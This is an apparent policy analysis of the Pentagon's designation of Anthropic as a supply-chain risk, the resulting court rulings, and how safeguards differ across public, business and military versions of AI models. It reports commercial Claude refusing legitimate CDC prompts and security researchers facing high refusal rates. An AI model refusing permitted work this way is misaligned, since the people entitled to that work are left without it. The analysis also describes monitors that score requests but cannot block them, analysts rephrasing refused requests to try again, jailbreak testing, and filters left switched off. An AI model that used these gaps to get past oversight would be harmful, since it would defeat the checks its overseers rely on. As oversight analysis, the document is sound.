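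The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk the company posed. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 March (6 March in the appeals court's account) the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defence companies. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

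### What the designation covers

The posts and the formal designations differed greatly in scope. The table sets out the four measures and their fate.

| Measure | Who had to stop dealing with Anthropic | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency, civilian or military | The district court blocked it on 26 March and ruled against most of the agencies on 27 August |
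| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company that does business with the military, in all its work | The district court blocked it on 26 March; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors, in buying for national security systems | The district court blocked it on 26 March and found it unlawful on 27 August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors, in supplying the department's information systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

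Hegseth's post was the most dangerous for Anthropic because it threatened the company's access to computing power. Anthropic can manage without the Pentagon's money, but it needs computers to train and run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent it computing power and resell Claude, and all three also sell to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the post required each of them to choose between Anthropic and the military.

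The designation under section 3252 was much narrower. It kept Anthropic out of contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. Government lawyers narrowed it further in court, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said a defence contractor could still use Claude on commercial work and on work for other federal agencies. They also said the contractor could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor.

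The government did not defend the wider boycott. Its lawyers asked the court to disregard Hegseth's sentence about "any commercial activity", arguing that he could not have meant something he had no power to order. But Hegseth never withdrew the sentence, and the lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it. The district court noted that the Pentagon could enforce such a boycott quietly, by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it.

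A contractor deciding whether to keep using Claude has to consider that possibility as well as the law. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Michael encouraged caution on 3 September, a week after the government lost in San Francisco, by posting that Anthropic was still a designated risk "for the Defense Industrial Base". This was accurate, since the section 4713 designation remained in force, but he did not explain how much narrower it was than the original boycott. After the September ruling, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company may find stopping entirely easier than checking which of its teams use Claude on which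 contracts.

### Two statutes, two results

Section 3252 began as a 2010 measure against counterfeit parts and malicious code. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

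Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and includes the word "manipulate". Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges to an exclusion under Section 4713, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

In San Francisco, Judge Lin found that section 3252 targets covert acts and that Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It dropped that argument after Anthropic showed that it had no access to models after delivering them, and then argued that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. Judge Lin replied that many technology suppliers could sabotage their own products this way, and that only Anthropic's questions and public criticism distinguished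 it from them.

She also found that officials had not followed the statute's procedure. Hegseth did not discuss a less intrusive measure in any of his six letters to congressional committees. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but this one came from Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. She concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, partly because Michael told Amodei that a deal was "very close" the day after the designation, and because the government kept discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company.

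The D.C. Circuit's majority gave section 4713 a much broader meaning. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has no remote off switch, but the judges pointed out that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old versions forever.

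The majority also described an incident that had alarmed Michael, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Judge Lin gave the incident little weight because nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

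The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The courts' constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile.

Judge Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Officials had praised Claude for two years while the same limits were in force, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential.

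There is evidence for both views. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its contracts, and it was punished one day after refusing the clause, which fits the majority's explanation. But the refusal was also a public statement, and Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. This strongly suggests that speech played a part. It is less clear whether the Pentagon would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Judge Lin was also considering the two posts of 27 February, which called the company "woke" and attacked its "arrogance", whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the formal exclusion.

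The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Judge Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Under that decision, the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to reply before applying such a label. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to apply the label first and hear the company's reply afterwards. It added that any breach of the statute's notice rules had done no harm, since the Pentagon sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, received a response and rejected it on 3 June.

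Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so requires deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that officials dislike. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

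On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though the congressional record shows that legislators had different threats in mind.

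The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Further appeals could last for years, and the designation under section 4713 stands until a court decides otherwise.

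### What the pressure cost Anthropic

Most of the evidence about commercial harm comes from Anthropic. It told the district court in declarations that more than 100 business customers had contacted it to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with the company, and that investors had raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The government did not dispute that defence contractors had begun to review their use of Claude and that many were looking to end it.

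Trade associations for government contractors gave Anthropic some support, telling the court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". The associations had their own interest in the case because they feared similar treatment for other members, but the losses they described extended beyond Anthropic's.

The largest figures are Anthropic's forecasts. The company said that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". According to Krumins and Ligon, Anthropic described possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions in its emergency motion to the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation, calling the danger a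 "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

Anthropic took in more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year. The government argued in court that the company's growth was a sign that it had suffered little. Judge Lin gave this argument almost no weight because she had blocked the boycott, the presidential ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, only four weeks after the two posts. Growth after that date does not show what would have happened if those measures had stayed in force.

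No court has suspended the designation under section 4713, and Anthropic grew very fast while it was in effect, so the company can clearly survive being barred from the Pentagon's own systems. Revenue might have grown even faster without the designation, and a total for the whole company could hide a heavy loss of business from defence contractors. But the forecast of billions in losses depended on the wider measures, and the courts never left those in effect long enough to test it.

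### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Hegseth had other vendors, but moving the work to them took months. The 180-day period for removing Claude ended at the start of September. About a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved that month, and the Pentagon expected to finish by October.

The ban also depended on Anthropic's cooperation, because Hegseth's directive required the company to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Krumins and Ligon note that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit this requirement was inconsistent with forbidding other contractors to use the same model. The Pentagon could argue that it needed time to replace a product its staff used every day, but if it feared imminent sabotage, it would presumably have wanted to stop using the product sooner.

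### Pressure from customers, staff and investors

Consumers and businesses can also put pressure on a lab over its military work. OpenAI amended its surveillance terms in March after public criticism, although no court or regulator had ordered it to. This suggests a lab with hundreds of millions of users is sensitive to its reputation, but OpenAI may have been responding to its staff as much as to its customers.

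According to the court docket that Krumins and Ligon compiled, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic on 13 March. They filed it in their personal capacities, even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Investors and foundations, including Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, joined another brief supporting the company.

Sales figures are a poor guide to how many customers cared about the dispute, because people change chatbots for many reasons, and a new model or a lower price can easily hide the effect of a controversy. Anthropic's growth afterward shows that its refusal did not drive most civilian buyers away, but the refusal may not have caused that growth.

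Civilian customers also have less leverage than the Pentagon. A consumer who dislikes OpenAI's contract can cancel a subscription, and a company can switch suppliers, but neither can forbid others to deal with OpenAI. Many large businesses are federal contractors themselves, and they pass the government's pressure on to the lab even if they don't object to its safety limits. The customers who wrote to Anthropic in March were worried about what the government might do to them.

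### What this does to a safety limit

If the worst outcome is a lost contract, keeping a limit that the Pentagon wants removed costs Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. If officials can also frighten away civilian customers, Anthropic estimates that it could lose at least $2 billion, twenty times as much. The lab would have to multiply that figure by the chance that officials carry out the threat and the courts let them. Even a one-in-ten chance would add $200 million to the expected cost of the limit, twice the contract's annual value.

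Anthropic's success in court in San Francisco reduces that chance, since the government could not defend the broadest measure and a judge blocked it within four weeks. But four weeks is a long time for a start-up that depends on a few large customers or is about to raise money. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once and had a product that customers badly wanted. A smaller lab might give in to a threat it would eventually have defeated in court.

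The D.C. Circuit's ruling increases the risk for every lab that wants to supply the Pentagon. If Anthropic was excluded for its refusal and not for its criticism, as the majority held, then refusing quietly offers no protection. An earlier agreement offers little protection either, because the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits in July 2025. The majority's definition of "manipulate" might also cover technical safeguards. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over the safeguards on its classified deployment. If it changed them in a way that blocked a lawful military task, the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI had manipulated the model to deny its use. A court might treat OpenAI's case differently from Anthropic's, but OpenAI could not be sure of that in advance.

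A lab that has never signed a military contract may still face exclusion, because its model can enter the Pentagon's systems through a contractor's product. But officials have less reason to depend on such a lab and fewer occasions to quarrel with it over terms.

So the case gives labs a financial reason to avoid promising limits they might later have to defend. It is unclear how strongly it has affected them. Anthropic kept both limits. OpenAI signed on the day of the ban, so the ban is unlikely to explain terms it had already negotiated, though Hegseth's threats may have influenced them. Google accepted weaker terms in April, after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, but it may have been willing to accept them anyway.

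### The buyer's freedom to drop a supplier

The government's lawyers presented the designation as a matter of trust. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Sharon Swingle argued for the Pentagon that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier that has already refused two uses on principle may refuse a third, and a commander who builds a plan around a model needs to know that the next version will still do the job.

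Testing only partly addresses this concern. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware. Katsas and Rao raised the same point at the May hearing, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI's and Google's models are opaque too, but the Pentagon objected to Anthropic in particular because it believed the company might use the opacity to impose its own views.

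Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government which does not trust a model can stop buying it. Judge Lin agreed, and her orders left the Pentagon free to end its contracts and switch suppliers. The freedom to choose a supplier is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to replace Claude, but a poor reason to tell Amazon to stop renting computers to Anthropic or the Treasury to stop using Claude for office work.

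The Pentagon's contractors are the difficult cases. If the Pentagon stops buying Claude but a weapons-maker builds it into a targeting system, the Pentagon still relies on a supplier it does not trust. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to an inquiry into every contractor's use of the model. Judge Lin suggested that ordinary procurement rules could deal with the problem because they restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies that the government has formally barred. However, those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which could well include much of the Claude that contractors use.

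The Pentagon can use a contract clause to bar its contractors from using a particular model in Pentagon work, and the government's lawyers accepted in court that such a ban doesn't require a section 3252 designation. The clause would remove Claude from military systems without the government declaring Anthropic a danger to national security. Contractors could still use Claude for other work, such as payroll.

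## How safeguards differ between public, business and military versions

A limit in a contract is more effective if the lab can detect or prevent breaches, and its ability to do so depends on which version of the model the customer uses. Suppose someone asks a model to write a working exploit, a program that uses a known flaw in a company's remote-access server to take control of it. The same request could come from a criminal trying to break in, a bank's security team checking its own servers, or a military cyber unit targeting a foreign network.

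The table shows how three versions of Claude and OpenAI's service for classified networks handle the request. The Claude Gov column is based on facts that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed in August 2026. The last column is based on OpenAI's own description, which no outsider has confirmed.

| | Public Claude | Claude for a business | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service |
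|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has the lab trained the model to refuse? | Requests Anthropic considers harmful | The same | Less, especially in military and intelligence work | Unknown, though OpenAI supplies no model without safety training |
| Which classifier sees the request? | Anthropic's, which can block it | The same | A monitor that scores it but cannot block it | OpenAI's own |
| Who can read the logs? | Anthropic | A few Anthropic reviewers if the system flags something, or only the customer under newer arrangements | Not Anthropic | Perhaps security-cleared OpenAI staff |
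| Who can cut off access? | Anthropic | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors, but not Anthropic | OpenAI, by ending the contract after a breach |

### The public product

The court described three layers of protection on commercial Claude: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept its usage policy. The trained behavior is part of the model, so it remains wherever the model is deployed. The real-time safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that Anthropic can improve without retraining the model, but they work only where someone runs them. The usage policy takes effect only when a person discovers a breach and acts on it.

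A member of the public who asks Claude for an exploit will probably not get it. The classifiers on Anthropic's generally released models check both the request and the answer, and block work such as writing malware or offensive exploits, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the system could also pass a blocked question about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic keeps the conversation for at least 30 days, scans it automatically and can act against the user's account.

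Fable and Mythos have the same underlying model, but Anthropic supplies Mythos only to approved partners. Fable, the public version, has additional safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A lab can therefore turn one trained model into a public product or a restricted one by changing the safeguards and who has access.

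### The business account

The bank's security team normally gets the same model and the same classifiers, so its first request for the exploit fails too. The main difference is in how long the lab keeps the data. Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which the lab discards each prompt and answer after processing them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

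Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through, or spread a spying campaign over many sessions. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

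Banks, hospitals and law firms often have duties of confidentiality that make even this difficult. On 19 August OpenAI announced an alternative, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. Customers keep the content on their own systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customers hold. Automated checks look for patterns across the content, and OpenAI's staff learn an alert's category and severity but never see the content itself, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

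Anthropic responded in September with a similar system that sends alerts to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Anthropic is introducing the system in stages and lets eligible customers use Fable with zero retention in the meantime. Real-time classifiers still check all of these customers' traffic, according to *Covered Models*, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if a customer misuses it.

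Both systems should work well when a thief has stolen an employee's password, since the bank and the lab both want to stop the thief. They work less well if the customer itself is misusing the model. Anthropic's alert would then go to the people responsible, though Anthropic could still block individual requests.

### Identity checks for security researchers

A bank's security team can have a good reason to ask a model for an exploit. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that security staff were meeting high refusal rates across the frontier labs' models. OpenAI responded with Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users fewer refusals at two levels, Blue and Red.

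OpenAI's Blue and Red access levels change different safeguards. For the models OpenAI offered in August, Blue turned off the separate screening of hacking requests but did not change the model's training. Red gave access to models that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to be better at hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the results of its tests of this difference, which used requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits together and getting around login checks.

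| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber (older) | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference, so trained refusals accounted for nearly all the blocking on these requests. OpenAI wrote the test and aimed it at the riskiest work, and Blue probably helps more with everyday tasks such as analysing malware. Even so, the result suggests that switching off the classifiers would not be enough for a military customer who wants a model to write exploits, and that the customer would need a model trained differently.

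OpenAI has since become stricter with its newest models. Under OpenAI's rules as of late November, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, and only organisations with Red access can get fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval on top of Red access. The customer must also connect from approved internet addresses and, if it has zero data retention, set up the automated pattern checks described above.

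Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must have a paid plan and a physical security key, and pass an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI vets companies as organisations and has a separate application for governments. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

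OpenAI can revoke the access, and a user who turns off the required account security may lose it. After finding a fault in its identity verification, OpenAI removed the affected people from Blue until they reapplied.

Anthropic has made similar exceptions since at least May 2025, when it disclosed that it let some users use models without the usual restrictions on output. Its staff vetted each one manually, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, followed the rules and protected its information.

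If OpenAI approves the bank for Red, the bank's security team will probably get the exploit, but OpenAI still monitors the account and can close it. A lab can therefore supply a model that rarely refuses expert requests and still control who uses it. On the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic gave up that control as well.

### A government agency on the commercial model

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. The court's order does not describe the prompts, but a disease agency has reason to ask about dangerous germs. Labs screen biology questions closely because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon.

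Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to get the model working for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The government's lawyers later repeatedly cited the model's refusals as evidence against Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or careless, or was unhappy with the solution.

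Refusing an agency's legitimate request is the opposite failure from helping a criminal, and it can also lead to deaths if it delays work during an outbreak. The safeguards were designed for members of the public, some of whom lie about who they are. They make less sense for an agency whose identity and purpose the lab already knows. The case is therefore a good argument for a version with different refusals, but it does not show that Anthropic had to give up its ability to see how the agency used that version.

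### Claude Gov on a classified network

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced it. Anthropic made it by fine-tuning Claude, which means training the existing model further for a narrower purpose. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says Claude Gov is "less prone to refuse" requests that Anthropic would prohibit from civilians, such as help with military operations or threat analysis.

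The military cyber unit would probably get its exploit, because the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and Anthropic listed software projects for such operations among Claude's military uses. There is no public data on how often Claude Gov refuses this kind of request.

A monitor records a risk score for the prompt, but it cannot block the request or change the answer. Anthropic sees neither the score nor the prompt, so it gets no warning from the monitor when someone breaks its terms. Presumably the Pentagon or the contractor running the platform can read the scores, and an official could then use them to look for misuse inside the department.

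The model does not learn or change on its own after delivery, and Anthropic cannot send it small updates the way software companies do. Instead, it has to train a complete replacement. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the replacement with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers.

Anthropic cannot directly change Claude on the Pentagon's classified network. This protects the Pentagon from interference during an operation, but it makes faults slower to fix. If researchers find a new way to trick Claude, Anthropic can adjust the classifiers on its public product, but on the classified network it can only warn the Pentagon and offer a new model.

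Anthropic's limits on military use are therefore "purely contractual", in the court's words. Anthropic could add a technical limit by training Claude Gov to refuse surveillance of Americans, but the model could miss some cases because it has only the information that the user and the surrounding software provide. That information may not show that a list of phones belongs to Americans, or that other analysts are running the same search on a million more. An analyst who received a refusal could also describe the task differently and try again, and Anthropic would never find out.

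### What OpenAI could verify

OpenAI designed its cloud-only classified service to give itself more control. The model runs behind OpenAI's "safety stack", a set of classifiers and other checks the company can update, and cleared safety researchers and engineers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also accused other labs of reducing their guardrails for national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. The court later made a similar finding about Claude Gov. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

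OpenAI has not explained how its checks work on a classified network, and the government redacted the "System Oversight" section of the contract. The public descriptions still give a rough idea of what the company could find out.

Classifiers can recognise a great deal from the wording of a request. Labs already detect requests for exploits in their public products, and OpenAI could presumably do the same on a classified system. If an officer openly asked for a system to track every American who attended a protest, a good classifier would probably flag the request, and OpenAI could have it block the request.

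The red lines mostly depend on facts outside the prompt. In the phone-location search described earlier, the classifier might receive only device numbers and map coordinates. Whether a model is directing a weapon depends on whether a person reviews the target after the model answers. Pentagon staff now use newer versions of ChatGPT on Maven, a military platform built by Palantir, as Vincent reported in September. On Maven, another company's software can write the prompts and act on the answers, so the step that crosses a red line may happen where OpenAI has no classifier.

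Mass surveillance also involves many requests, any one of which may look like ordinary intelligence work. Both labs tell their business customers that the most serious misuse often becomes visible only across many requests. To find it on a classified network, OpenAI would need stored logs and someone with permission to search them, and it has not claimed to have either. Its staff with security clearances might help, but a clearance does not give access to every secret programme. If they found a breach, they could not describe it to colleagues without clearances, who might include the people who decide whether to end the contract.

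OpenAI's design is therefore better than Anthropic's at catching blatant single requests, if it works as described. But catching those requests falls well short of verifying that nobody crosses the red lines. Amodei still exaggerates when he calls the design theatre, because a classifier that stops some forbidden requests provides some protection.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published a Pentagon document labelled as an update to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. The document called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", and listed testing and refining them among OpenAI's deliverables.

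OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be a draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

The documents leave some room for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document shows that on 6 February both sides agreed to a version of the update with the same number. The government's lawyer withdrew the initial confirmation within hours but did not say until days later that the version provided was not final. The lawyer promised the correct version but gave no date. OpenAI's 27 February contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of the section's text.

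It is quite plausible that the office that released the papers made a mistake, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the final contract would show whether it is true. But OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for such a model. The denials also concern a phrase in a contract and don't show how often the model OpenAI delivered refuses requests.

Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". It could, but a model might also refuse rarely because its maker removed refusals like those the CDC encountered and kept others. Anthropic advertised Claude Gov as refusing less while its contract still banned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Outsiders can't distinguish a sensible adjustment from a dangerous one without knowing which requests the model still refuses.

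### Do tests of the public model apply to the government version?

When labs release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities, its faults and the tests behind those findings. Some of the results should also apply to a government version built on the same model. If the public version of Claude has enough knowledge of chemistry to be dangerous, Claude Gov almost certainly does too, because fine-tuning for intelligence work would not normally erase that knowledge.

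Test results about refusals are much less likely to carry over between versions than results about abilities. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the extra training raised the share of advanced hacking requests it completed from 1.5 to 95 per cent. Its abilities changed far less. It was better than Sol at some hacking tasks and worse at one that involved writing reports, and OpenAI placed both models in the same risk category, "High" but below "Critical". No comparable figures exist for Claude Gov, whose training may have changed its refusals much less.

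Tests of the public product also include classifiers that a government version may lack. Even a lab can overlook this kind of difference between its own systems. Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological-weapons filters had been off during 133 million chats on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Its February risk report had not considered those platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

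No lab appears to have published safety results for a government version. Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that the models had gone through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its others, but it gave no figures. In February 2026 it wrote that it publishes a system card with each model release, yet there seems to be none for Claude Gov. Anthropic's regular risk reports may also omit Claude Gov. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they cover all "publicly deployed models" and models used inside the company that pose significant extra risk, and Claude Gov falls into neither category.

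There seem to be no separate results for the military versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok either. Secrecy justifies withholding some details, such as which intelligence tasks the testers tried, but it is a weaker reason for withholding an overall refusal rate or a list of the public safeguards that the government version lacks. OpenAI released such figures for GPT-5.6-Cyber on the day of its launch, although it left the full system card for later.

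## Who gets a new model first, and who is refused it

The right safeguards depend on who will use a model, so a lab must decide who will get it before finishing the release. It can offer the model to everyone, to businesses, to users it has vetted, to the government alone, or to nobody outside the company. The table shows how the lab's three roles and its safety framework affect each choice. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards are required at each tested level of dangerous capability.

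| Choice | Consumer revenue | Business commitments | Military interest | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Strongly in favour | In favour, since customers pay for the best model | Divided, since adversaries get the model too | Allows it once the safeguards can withstand anonymous users |
| Businesses only | Against | In favour | Mildly in favour, since contractors can use it | Easier to satisfy, since the lab knows its customers |
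| Vetted users | Against | In favour for those chosen, against for the rest | In favour if agencies are among them | In favour when the danger depends on who uses the model |
| Government only | Against | Against | Strongly in favour | Less risk from criminals, but the lab may not see how officials use the model |
| No release | Against | Against | Against, unless officials fear theft | In favour while the safeguards are too weak |

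Most of a lab's income comes from civilian customers, so it has a financial reason to release a model widely. A narrow release can cost money at first. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026, it promised them up to $100 million of free use, about as much as its Pentagon contract could have paid in a year. A lab can also combine rows of the table by selling a heavily guarded version to the public and giving a less guarded one to a few customers, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did later in 2026.

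### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It was a general-purpose model, but its skill at programming made it better than all but the most expert people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

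One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them before the announcement.

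Anthropic decided not to sell its Mythos model to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use Mythos to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

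Many of the partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Anthropic gave no dates for those talks, so it is unclear whether officials or companies learned of the model first. The public got an early hint when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the draft warned of coming models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

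On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations. By then, the original partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Starting with these companies made sense because a flaw fixed in Linux or a popular browser protects everyone who installs the update. But a regional hospital with its own booking software gained little from Glasswing unless someone scanned that software too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent computers to Anthropic and resell its models, and outsiders cannot tell whether those ties affected the selection.

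### From Mythos to Fable

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which is heavily safeguarded, and Anthropic's Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts the public release with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

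The case for releasing Fable was based on tests of its safeguards. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round safeguards. In over 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

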